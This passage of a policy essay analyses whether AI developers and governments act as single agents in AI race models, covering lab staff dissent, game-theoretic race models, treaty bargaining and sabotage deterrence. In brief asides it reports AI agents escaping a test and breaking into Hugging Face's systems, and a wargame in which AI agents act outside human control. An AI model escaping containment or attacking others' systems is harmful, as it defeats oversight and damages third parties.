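Anonymous sources can describe things that nobody would say under their own name, but outsiders can't check who they are. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report on employees' worries, and quotes a co-author who said that the level of concern was hard to overstate. AIWI found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. These cases show that some people are worried enough to take a risk, but sixteen cases among tens of thousands of employees are little evidence of what the rest think.

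An OpenAI employee gave a quite different picture in an online discussion. The employee said that most colleagues have no strong beliefs about where the technology is heading, much as an average Amazon employee need not have a view on the future of delivery drones. Most see their work as just a job, and care about their pay, their families and whether the work is interesting. The employee added that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, which makes a common culture impossible to maintain, and that people who arrive from Google or Amazon keep their old habits and cluster together.

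This is one person's impression, but the headcounts support the part about growth. If LinkedIn's figure is even roughly right, OpenAI has more than ten times as many employees as it had in November 2023, so at least nine in ten current employees arrived after the crisis. The letter supporting Altman is weak evidence about what the current staff think.

Another participant in the discussion objected that indifference had not always been normal at OpenAI, and that many early employees with strong views about the dangers had left. If so, the present staff are indifferent partly because people with strong views left or decided not to apply. Either way, forecasters would probably do better to picture today's OpenAI as a large group with weak opinions and a few small groups with strong ones than as two camps, one for safety and one for speed.

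### What holds a company together

The same crisis also supports treating OpenAI as one agent. More than nine in ten employees took the same side within days, and Sutskever regretted his part in Altman's dismissal and voted to reinstate him. The company then returned to its previous course. A forecaster who knew nothing of the board and assumed that OpenAI would keep raising money and releasing products would have predicted the company's actions in 2024 very well.

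The letter is strong evidence that OpenAI's staff could act together, but it doesn't show why they signed, and they had reasons to sign even if they disagreed about AI. Some trusted Altman. Employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company would have been worth much less without its leaders. Once most employees had signed, the others faced the prospect of staying at a company with few staff left.

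Shared ownership gives people in different departments a common interest. If a delay takes 5% off a company's value, an employee with shares worth $2 million loses $100,000, whether they work in sales or in safety. The effect grows as companies get closer to listing their shares, which both Anthropic and OpenAI spent 2026 preparing to do. But Sutskever testified when his stake was worth billions, so owning shares doesn't always keep people silent.

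Control over a few scarce resources also makes companies behave more like single agents than their staff's opinions would suggest. Training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power, and a handful of executives decide who gets it. A researcher who disagrees with them can argue or leave, but can't train a rival model without that computing power. The executives depend on investors and chip suppliers, who can favour a competitor if growth slows. By Krasner's argument about presidents, the executives' goals may predict who gets computing power better than other employees' goals do.

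Finally, people who disagree tend to leave. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 are seriously worried about its work. In one year, 20% of the worried employees and 10% of the others leave. The company then hires until it has 2,000 people, and 10% of the new hires are worried. It now has 240 + 113 = 353 worried employees, so their share has fallen from 30% to 18% even though nobody has changed their mind. If the worried employees had left at the same rate as everyone else, their share would still have fallen to 19%, so in a company that doubles every year, hiring affects the share much more than resignations.

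Departures can also make companies differ more from one another. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, as did Coxon, who later gave up on both companies. If worried researchers gather at one developer, each company becomes easier to model as a single agent, but a model in which all the companies have the same goals becomes less accurate.

### How a company can take a risk that every employee would reject

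Even if the staff all agreed, the company might not do what they want. Suppose a company cares only about financial returns. It can release an AI model that has a 1% chance of killing everyone, or hold it back and face a 2% chance of bankruptcy. The two choices are otherwise equally profitable. Shareholders get nothing in either disaster, so the company prefers the release, which has the lower chance of disaster. Any employee who would rather lose their job than die would hold the AI model back.

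Only employees can carry out the release, and high pay partly explains why they would. Three other mechanisms can work even on people whom money wouldn't persuade.

Selective hiring can reduce disagreement inside a company. A company can hire people who dislike conflict or have never thought about the risk of catastrophe, without seeking out people who are happy to take that risk. Managers may do this without noticing when they look for someone who will "fit in". The OpenAI employee who described colleagues' lack of strong views also said that many people worried about extinction refuse to join the company.

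Employees may also lack the information that would make them object. Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of a disastrous flaw, and three teams each find a different warning sign. Each sign is five times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't, and the signs are otherwise independent. A team that knows only its own sign should raise its estimate from 1% to about 5%. Someone who knew all three would multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and reach about 56%. If every employee would refuse to work on a release with at least a 20% chance of disaster, they would all refuse after seeing the three reports together, but nobody will refuse if each team sees only its own.

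The third mechanism works even when everybody knows everything. Say that ten engineers are preparing a release, and that any six of them can stop it by refusing to work. Stopping it is worth $100,000 to each of them. If fewer than six refuse, the release goes ahead and those who refused lose their jobs, at a cost of $50,000 each. When nobody else refuses, an engineer who does so pays $50,000 for nothing. Ten obedient engineers are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, although all ten would be better off if they refused together, which is an equilibrium too. An engineer who sees a 20% chance that exactly five others will refuse, and an 80% chance that fewer will, can expect

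0.2 × 100,000 − 0.8 × 50,000 = −20,000

from refusing, and so gets on with the release.

The engineers don't know what the others will do, and an open letter can solve that problem. In their letter about military AI, Google and OpenAI staff accused the government of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and added: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI who now works at a competitor, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. The 2023 letter worked the same way. Hardly anyone would have resigned alone to bring Altman back, but promising to leave together carried little risk for each signatory.

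Companies can make dissent riskier for employees. Until 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. The Information notes that OpenAI has since dropped the policy. It also reports that an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter during a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing rules. Of six named whistleblowers whom AIWI followed, one still works for the company where they raised concerns, and another won in court but can't find work.

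All of this can happen without a conspiracy. Companies in every industry divide up information and hire people who get on with their colleagues, usually for good reasons, and those that do both well tend to grow.

### How far the argument applies

These mechanisms show that a company could act against the wishes of its whole staff, but there are good reasons to think this is rare among AI developers.

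Most importantly, employees may approve of the risk. Suppose a researcher at one company believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if that company leads the field and a 13% chance if its main rival does. Staying at work is then the responsible choice, even at 10%. Coxon described this as the prevailing theory at Anthropic. It may be correct, since a leading company can show others which precautions are practical and has more influence over new laws. But researchers at the rival may believe the same about their own company, and the two groups can't both be right. If slowing down together would cut the risk to 5%, both groups should prefer that to racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found this view widespread among AI leaders, who feared that no company could slow down on its own. In that case, the obstacle to slowing down is competition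 between the companies rather than disagreement inside them.

The OpenAI employee's account suggests a different reply, that the company isn't overriding its staff if most of them have no strong view about the risk. The employee knew of only one colleague who had arguably lost a job for acting on fears of extinction, and called the circumstances complicated. Others left because they felt sidelined. This is some evidence against the company having a policy of firing dissenters, but it doesn't show that employees feel free to dissent, because those who expect to be sidelined may keep quiet.

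Refusal also hurts the company, because replacing a skilled engineer takes time. The replacement will often be less skilled, since the company would otherwise have hired that person first. A few people who understand a critical system may be able to delay a release without publishing an open letter.

The argument that AI companies select against worried people, or put pressure on them, can become impossible to refute. If a company has no policy against hiring such people, a critic can say that the selection happens through culture, and if the culture looks open, that the pressure is subtler. Each of these things does happen in some organisations, but a critic who can always propose another hidden mechanism has an explanation that would fit any evidence. The argument is stronger when it rests on something that can be checked, such as whether a warning from one team reached another, or whether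 people who objected to the last release got worse assignments afterwards.

### Safety work as a cover for power

According to a bleaker theory, which sets aside what employees want, a leading AI developer has one overriding drive, to become more powerful. It will employ sincere safety researchers, publish careful policies and support regulation in general terms, as long as none of this holds it back much. Whenever safety and power seriously conflict, it chooses power, and the people involved either find reasons to think this was the responsible choice or leave. The theory's defenders take Dennett's intentional stance towards the company. They claim that treating it as if it had this drive gives accurate predictions, without claiming that any particular executive thinks this way.

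It has some successes. The Superalignment team never received the computing power it was promised. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed out that OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states while its leaders were warning of disaster. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework just as it found it couldn't rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached the framework's "critical" threshold.

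But the same article reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release for that reason. OpenAI also paused parts of its development work after its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both steps slowed OpenAI down, which is especially damaging for a company in a race. The theory's defenders can answer that the delay was small, since OpenAI released Astra in early September and had already begun training a significantly more powerful successor by then. Anthropic's rejection of the military's terms is harder for them to explain. Some have called it a bid for power over the government, but if accepting and refusing a contract both count as seeking power, the theory can't predict which a company will do.

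"Power" is also too vague to settle many decisions. A company can gain influence by pleasing the government or by winning its researchers' trust, and when it isn't clear which would bring more influence, its leaders' convictions can determine the choice.

The OpenAI employee offered a more useful prediction, based on bargaining. Colleagues who build more capable AI models hate it when a safety review delays a release, but they mind much less if safety researchers take 5% of the computing power, and less still if a safety team does good work somewhere out of their way. So each side can get much of what it wants without the other giving up much. If so, safety research at a developer should be well funded and should seldom delay anything. A critic replied that safety work which never delays anything is only good publicity. Research can in fact make AI models safer without delaying them, but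 large safety budgets are compatible with both theories, so delays are the better test. The Astra episode is modest evidence against the bleaker theory, and a six-month delay while a rival went ahead would be strong evidence against it.

### Who can decide and who can block

The evidence supports different models for different decisions, even within one company. A training run needs the consent of the few people who control the computing power. Lobbying needs even fewer people, and most employees never see it, so a developer's staff can call for regulation while its lobbyists work against a particular bill. Publication is much less centralised, and Pachocki, Hubinger and Marks all wrote things that a marketing department would not have chosen. Some of the worst security failures involve no decision at all. For example, nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face.

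The table gives a starting point for a developer with a strong chief executive. The details vary by company, and in particular the board may have formal powers that it can't use in practice.

| Decision | Who can decide | Who can block | Model that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or pausing a large training run | Chief executive and heads of research | Board, by replacing the chief executive; investors and chip suppliers, by withholding resources | One actor, with the leaders' goals; bargaining for how teams share the computing power |
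| Releasing an AI model | Chief executive, usually after a safety review | Safety reviewers, if the rules give them a veto and the AI model reaches them; staff, if enough refuse together | Routines for ordinary releases; principal-agent model when a test result is worrying |
| Lobbying on a law | Senior executives and policy staff | Chief executive; other staff only by protesting publicly | One actor protecting its business; several actors for what employees say in public |
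| Protecting AI models and containing tests | Security staff, within a budget that executives set | Executives, by refusing money or delay; any careless team, by ignoring the rules | Routines, with principal-agent problems where safe practice slows people down |
| Publishing research or warnings | Research managers for official papers; individuals for personal statements | Managers and lawyers for official papers; hardly anyone once a person is ready to resign | Bargaining for official papers; separate individuals for personal statements |

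## Governments and companies as players in AI race models

Race models treat each company or country as a single player that makes one choice between speed and care, leaving out boards, safety reviewers and worried engineers. This keeps the mathematics simple, but the results then depend on whose payoffs the analyst gives that player.

### Teams with one safety level

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known early example. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so being more cautious makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works,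 where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI works, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival to the prize is worth *se*. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The two effects balance at

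*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a small lead has to cut its precautions to keep it.

The risk depends heavily on enmity. If *e* falls to 0.5, the two ignorant teams choose full safety and the disaster never happens. Suppose each team's founders would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while its engineers would find it half as bad. In the model, the risk of disaster is 50% if the founders choose both teams' safety levels and zero if the engineers do.

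Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, since fewer teams usually means less danger. In the example, going from five teams to four cuts the risk from 80% to 75%. But a merger removes a player only if the merged group acts as a single agent. Two former rivals who keep their own staff and computing power inside a joint project may keep neglecting safety to beat each other.

### From teams to countries

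More recent models often have countries as players. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Firms don't appear because the game assumes that countries guide what firms do. The paper also describes the 2013 model as an analysis of countries' choices, although the players in that model are development teams.

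The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk of catastrophe. Countries on the same path have equal chances of winning, while a country on the baseline path beats an accelerating rival with probability *x*, which is less than a half. Let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3. If neither accelerates, each expects 6. A country that accelerates alone expects

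0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − *c* = 7.6 − *c*,

so accelerating pays if *c* is below 1.6. The general condition is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. When it holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. When *c* is higher, the countries face a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both Nash equilibria.

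The assumption about firms can change the game. Suppose *c* is 2, so that two governments could settle on the slower path, but a leading firm in each country makes the choice. If the firm's owners would receive the same prizes but bear only half of the harm, *c* is 1 for them, and they accelerate. The governments have a chance to cooperate only if they can control their firms.

Abraham and colleagues list many limitations, including that countries may gain and lose different amounts, hold private information, read the same information differently or move at different times, and that government decisions depend on more than simple payoffs. They also say a fuller model would include private firms and more states. That model would add firms as separate players but would still treat each government as a single agent.

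A divided government matters more in the longer version of the game, where countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Restraint can last because each side values the returns from ordinary AI progress before then. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, a country can expect nine rounds of these returns. A leader who has a 25% chance of losing office each round, and who cares only about returns while in office, can expect about two (0.675/(1 − 0.675), where 0.675 = 0.9 × 0.75). A rival's threat to end the arrangement therefore deters the leader much less than it would deter the country.

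RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, June 2026) presents another two-player game, in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that doesn't share human goals.

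The same equations can describe firms or countries. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, AI capabilities become risky when they run ahead of safety research. Two evenly matched firms can hold capabilities to the pace of safety research only if the yearly risk from racing is at least as large as the extra yearly profit growth that racing would bring them both. If racing adds three percentage points of growth, such firms will race at any yearly risk of disaster below 3%, because a disaster hurts them only by ending their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Anyone who applies the result to governments therefore has to change the payoffs.

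### When starting a race pays

A simpler game, based on the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, shows what changes when a player has factions. Two evenly matched countries can each build superintelligence or refrain. Winning is worth *W*, losing is worth −*W*, a catastrophe is worth −9*W* to each country, and if neither builds, both get 0. Whichever country's AI comes first, its makers lose control of it with probability *p*, which causes the catastrophe.

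A country that builds while its rival refrains is sure to come first, so it expects

(1 − *p*)*W* − 9*pW* = (1 − 10*p*)*W*.

Starting a race is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is below 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. A stag hunt is a coordination game in which both sides like mutual restraint best, but each wants to build if the other will. More generally, if a catastrophe is *d* times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + *d*). The payoff from losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a country whose rival refrains can't lose. Fear of what a victorious China or America would do is therefore a reason to start first only if one country expects the other to build.

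The models treat a country as a single player by giving it one value for winning, *W*, although winning isn't worth the same to everyone in the country. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the people who control it unprecedented power at home, and that an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also doubts whether the winning state would remain stable. *The Manhattan Trap* deliberately assumes that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival, to show that the case for racing fails on its own terms. Even so, its argument about power at home implies that different people in one state have different reasons to race.

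Suppose that a leader who expects to control the technology privately values winning at 3*W* and agrees with everyone else about how bad the catastrophe would be. The leader expects to gain from starting a race if 3(1 − *p*)*W* > 9*pW*, so *p* must be below 25%. An opposition party that expects the government never to hold another fair election if it wins the race would have a threshold below 10%. If the party thinks a catastrophe would be 19 times as bad as winning would be good, its threshold is 5%.

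### Three factions, three rules

A country's three factions might accept the same estimate of *p* but have different thresholds, say 5%, 10% and 25%. Whether the country starts a race then depends on its decision procedure.

| Decision procedure | Builds first if *p* is below | At *p* = 7% | At *p* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every faction has a veto | 5% | Refrains | Refrains |
| Majority rule | 10% | Builds | Refrains |
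| Any faction can act alone | 25% | Builds | Builds |

Under majority rule, the middle faction decides, as it did on the board choosing a release date. Under any one of these rules the country behaves exactly like a single player, so a race model can in principle treat each country as one player. The model has to use the threshold of whichever faction is decisive under the rule, and it may not be possible to derive that threshold from "the national interest".

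A country can also have different rules for different ways of reaching the same end. A large public programme needs money from the legislature, where several groups may be able to block it, but a president and a few officials might start a smaller one in secret. At *p* = 15%, a forecaster who saw the legislature vote down a public programme would be wrong to conclude that the country was not building.

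### Once the rival is building

Suppose the rival has started and *p* is 15%. If the middle faction's country joins in, the two sides are equally likely to win, so winning and losing cancel out and the faction expects −9 × 0.15*W* = −1.35*W*. If the country stays out, it loses unless there is a catastrophe, so the faction expects −0.85*W* − 1.35*W* = −2.2*W*. Joining is better by 0.85*W*.

The other factions also favor joining, because the risk of catastrophe is the same whether the country joins or not. A faction that values winning at *w* and losing at *l* gains (1 − *p*)(*w* − *l*)/2 from joining, which is positive if it prefers winning to losing. Once the rival builds, a veto, a majority vote and one person's order all lead to the same decision, which is the best argument for treating countries as single players in a race model. Knowing about a government's internal disagreements helps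 predict whether it will start a race but adds little to predicting how it will respond to a rival that starts one.

Unanimity depends on two assumptions: that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, and that a country which holds back can't win. A participant in the discussion under the essay pointed out that if the loser's AI could also go out of control, holding back could be best even against a rival that builds. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop the second assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, a state that pauses to maximise safety can still win, and its AI is then safe, whereas racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

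Suppose two evenly matched states each value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −*C*. If they are moderately uncertain how much capability superintelligence requires, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that a state should pause even against a racing rival once *C* exceeds about 2.2. If they are more certain, extra speed is more likely to decide the race, and the threshold rises to about 8.9. Factions that put *C* at 2 and at 5 would therefore disagree about how to respond to a racing rival in the first case and agree to race in the second. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their players are a simplification. They describe real policy as the result of "nested games" within each nation, such as when an American governing party makes short-term decisions to win the next presidential election.

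Division has its largest effect on whether an agreement lasts. Return to the simpler game at *p* = 15%, with majority rule in both countries, and suppose both have promised to refrain. Let *r* be the probability that the rival builds anyway. The middle faction expects −2.2*rW* from keeping the promise. If it breaks the promise, it expects −0.5*W* when the rival has refrained and −1.35*W* when the rival has built. Keeping it is better as long as

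−2.2*r* ≥ −0.5(1 − *r*) − 1.35*r*,

or *r* is at most 37%. If officials see a 40% chance that some agency or company in the other country is building without permission, they will build too. Majorities in both countries wanted restraint, and they get a race because neither could be sure who else in the other country was able to act. Secrecy makes this worse. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide new capabilities for longer, because a cheat has built up a lead by the time the other side notices.

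But sometimes a country's leaders, rather than a faction, break an agreement. Abraham and colleagues mention the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for restraint between adversaries. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded a secret germ-weapons programme with its leadership's approval, a breach that a unitary model explains well.

### Negotiating abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of such agreements in "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988). He described negotiators as playing a two-level game, in which they bargain both with foreign governments and with the legislators, ministries and interest groups whose consent they need at home. Putnam called the agreements that would win consent at home a country's win-set. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

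Suppose American and Chinese negotiators are discussing a pause in training the largest AI models. China's leadership wants at least four months, to give its developers time to catch up, and would accept anything up to 18. In Washington, the security agencies would accept up to 12 months, Congress up to nine and the commerce department up to six. If all three must agree, the American win-set runs from zero to six months, and the two countries can settle on anything from four to six. If the president needs only two of the three, the range of possible deals widens to between four and nine months.

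An American president who wants the pause as short as possible may prefer the first arrangement, even though it allows fewer agreements. The president can truthfully say that the commerce department will block anything over six months. Putnam took this idea from Thomas Schelling, who had observed that a negotiator who is unable to concede more can sometimes get better terms. So a divided government may bargain more effectively than a united one, as long as the division still leaves some agreement that both sides would accept. If the commerce department would accept at most three months, no agreement would be possible.

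Putnam also distinguished voluntary from involuntary defection. A government defects voluntarily when it breaks an agreement because it gains by doing so, as in the prisoner's dilemma. It defects involuntarily when its leader wants to keep the agreement but can't win approval for it at home, as when the US Senate refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles, which Woodrow Wilson had helped to write. Inspections and penalties discourage voluntary defection but don't help a leader who lacks the votes. That leader may need a concession to show to opponents at home.

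Division within governments can make an agreement possible. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. Putnam argued that neither government would have adopted its policy without foreign pressure, and that the pressure worked because an influential group in each government already wanted the policy. A model with one player per country omits those groups. Similarly, Chinese demands for slower AI development might help American officials who want the same thing, and American demands might help their Chinese counterparts.

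### Washington and Beijing in 2026

American policy towards Anthropic in 2026 is hard to attribute to one player. The Department of War wanted terms for military use of Anthropic's AI that the company rejected. Yet Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, cites reports that the US military planned operations in Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model then about 20 months old. Graylin attributes the model's age to security accreditation, which can take more than a year. If the reports are right, the department's leaders were in dispute with a supplier whose product its planners relied on, and the process for approving software had determined which version they had.

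Chip policy was also inconsistent. After steadily tightening controls on chip sales to China, the US government allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. The Chinese government then required its companies to get approval before buying any. According to Graylin, remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that American firms had sold none. If each country wanted only to win a race, the US would not have offered China the chips, and China would not have hesitated to buy them.

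A united government might have made either decision. It might sell chips because it also cares about export revenue, or refuse them because it wants its own chip industry. Graylin reports that Chinese officials have pressed some leading laboratories to adapt their AI models to domestic chips before release, which is consistent with the second motive. But a government with several goals has to weigh them against each other, and officials responsible for trade, security and industry probably weigh them differently. The test that economists used on married couples would help distinguish a united government with several goals from a divided one. If responsibility for chip exports moved from one department to another for unrelated reasons and the policy changed, it would be wrong to model the government as a single player.

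China's rules on AI show some signs of bargaining between ministries. In April 2023 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published strict draft rules for generative AI. That July, it and six other government bodies jointly issued the final version, which was milder and exempted systems that developers don't offer to the public. Ministries that promote industry had reason to want those changes, though the regulator may simply have listened to comments from companies.

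The evidence on Chinese firms is clearer. Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, says the laboratories there are fierce commercial rivals. Several of them release AI models for anyone to download, and he gives each a different motive: Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud services, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted software developers to build on its products. If he is right, what can look from abroad like a national strategy is correlated behaviour, and persuading one firm to stop wouldn't necessarily affect the others. He also says that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous in January 2025, which suggests that the Chinese state wasn't guiding the company's choices.

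Graylin accepts that the Chinese state can still direct these firms when it thinks vital interests are at stake. So treating China as a single player may be a poor model of what Chinese developers ordinarily do, but a good model of what they would do after a direct order from the leadership. His essay also treats each country as a single player, comparing the United States to a hunter chasing a stag (superintelligence) and China to one collecting hares (practical uses of AI). That may be a fair summary of where most of the money goes, but no American institution chose to pursue superintelligence on the country's behalf.

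### Is China racing?

Some critics regard the race between the United States and China as partly a Western narrative. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued that the two countries were not yet in a race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were giving away many leading AI models. They also cited research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor visible investment supported the view that China was racing to AGI.

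Alibaba is the usual example given to show that China is racing. Roussel and colleagues report that opponents of a moratorium point to its chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement is good evidence about Alibaba, but concluding that China is racing also requires evidence that China's leadership shares Wu's aim, or would let Alibaba pursue it at the expense of other goals.

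Statements from Washington are more explicit. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 plan for AI. The commission's recommendation was only advice, and Katzke and Futerman observed at the end of 2024 that it had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy. The critics' claim is therefore reasonable for 2025 if it means that prominent Americans had declared a race against a government that had not visibly joined it, though public evidence can't rule out a secret state programme. The claim doesn't extend to companies, because Graylin estimated in 2026 that the best Chinese AI models were only two to three months behind the American ones.

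Describing AI development as a race between countries can cause such a race. In the game at *p* = 15%, American officials should build if they think there is a 50% chance that China will, but not if they think the chance is 20%. If they treat every announcement by a Chinese company as a decision by China, their estimate may rise from 20% to 50% without any change in Chinese policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the case for racing could become self-fulfilling in this way. They leave open whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless, but consider such certainty unrealistic.

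### Threats of sabotage

Deterrence is another way to prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, no state tries to build superintelligence alone because it expects its rivals to disable the project, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres as a last resort. Their TIME article for a general audience, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, treats the American player as a country but the Chinese and Russian players as individual leaders, describing what "the U.S." might rationally do and then what Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do.

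*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, restates the argument as a series of premises. Two of them are that China will sabotage an American project to avoid being disempowered, and that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. The name-replacement check breaks each premise into several conditions. For China to sabotage the project, its intelligence services must notice it in time, its leaders must believe them and order an attack, and some unit must be able to carry it out. For the United States to back down, the president must take the threat seriously and order the companies to stop, and the companies must obey.

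An attacker needs little unity, since a leader and one competent agency can carry out a cyberattack without the consent of other ministries. Nuclear deterrence has likewise worked between governments whose armed services quarrel constantly. The country under threat needs more unity, because its government can't comply unless it can stop its own developers. The attacker must also be able to restrain its own agencies. If any Chinese agency can attack American data centres without permission, the United States gains no safety by complying.

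Whether a threat deters also depends on who decides. At *p* = 7%, the middle faction in the earlier example expects to gain 0.3*W* by building first. Suppose sabotage would end the project and leave the country *W* worse off. A chance of sabotage above 0.3/1.3, or 23%, would then deter the middle faction. The leader who values winning at 3*W* expects to gain 2.16*W*, so deterring the leader would take a chance above 2.16/3.16, or 68%. A threat that seems sufficient based on an estimate of the national interest may therefore not deter the person in charge.

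Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a related objection, that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers on both sides already believe in it. They fear that someone won't "get the word", a phrase associated with Kennedy's reaction when an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis. This objection is more about whether decision-makers share information than whether they share goals, so better communication could partly answer it. Their other doubts would apply even if each state were perfectly united. Better algorithms and hardware would gradually reduce the need for large data centres, leaving fewer targets to bomb, and stronger computer security could leave missiles as the only workable threat.

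A government also can't easily punish a covert attack if it doesn't know who carried it out, as Karl Mueller discusses in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Mueller also stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, the technology can do. This makes leaders' sources of information part of the deterrent. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. His approach needs unity too, since a promise of restraint is worth little from a government that can't make its agencies and companies keep it.

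### When a crisis centralises authority

Defenders of treating a government as a single player can reply that governments are most united when the stakes are highest. In an emergency, decisions move from departments to the head of government and a few advisers, who have to act quickly and in secret. Legislators and rival officials who would normally object often go along. A president can take over negotiations that a dozen agencies had been conducting separately, and China's leaders can give direct orders to firms they usually leave to compete. If a race to superintelligence ended in a confrontation over one data centre, a two-player model might describe that confrontation quite well.

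This defence is largely right about who decides, but the country may not act on the interests an analyst had assigned to it. In the three-faction example, an emergency might replace majority rule with one person's order. If that person is the leader with the 25% threshold, then at *p* = 15% the country will start to build, though it would have refrained in normal times. Treating the country as a single agent is then more accurate than before, but the old estimate of its threshold is wrong.

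Even a small group at the top needs to agree on what is happening. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four exercises in which participants played senior American officials advising the president during a massive cyberattack. At first nobody knew who was responsible, and participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They later learned that the attackers were AI agents acting outside anyone's control. The exercises don't show that crises centralise authority, because the designers put all the participants in one meeting from the start.

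A leader can also have authority over the government without having authority over the technology. By Graylin's figures, American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI infrastructure for 2025 to 2027, so private firms can pay for a great deal themselves, although Katzke and Futerman expected that only well-resourced states in control of laboratories, data centres and chip factories could develop superintelligence. A president who takes charge in an emergency would still depend on the companies' engineers to explain what an AI model can do and to shut it down.

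Much of a race also takes place before anyone calls it a crisis. Over several years, officials grant export licences, utilities connect data centres and executives approve training runs, each for their own reasons. By the time a president and a few advisers decide whether to race, those decisions may have left them with few options, because the project is nearly finished and a rival has noticed it.

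## Arguments that depend on how many insiders must go along

Even a president who can decide alone needs other people to carry out the decision. If the order is illegal, the outcome depends on how many people must help, how many could stop it and whether anyone tells the public. Describing this as "the government seizes total power" leaves out these factors, because it treats the person giving the order and the people who would have to obey as a single agent.

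Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote about these people in their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, explained the argument in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

1. Seizing power illegally has required many people to help, or at least not to resist.
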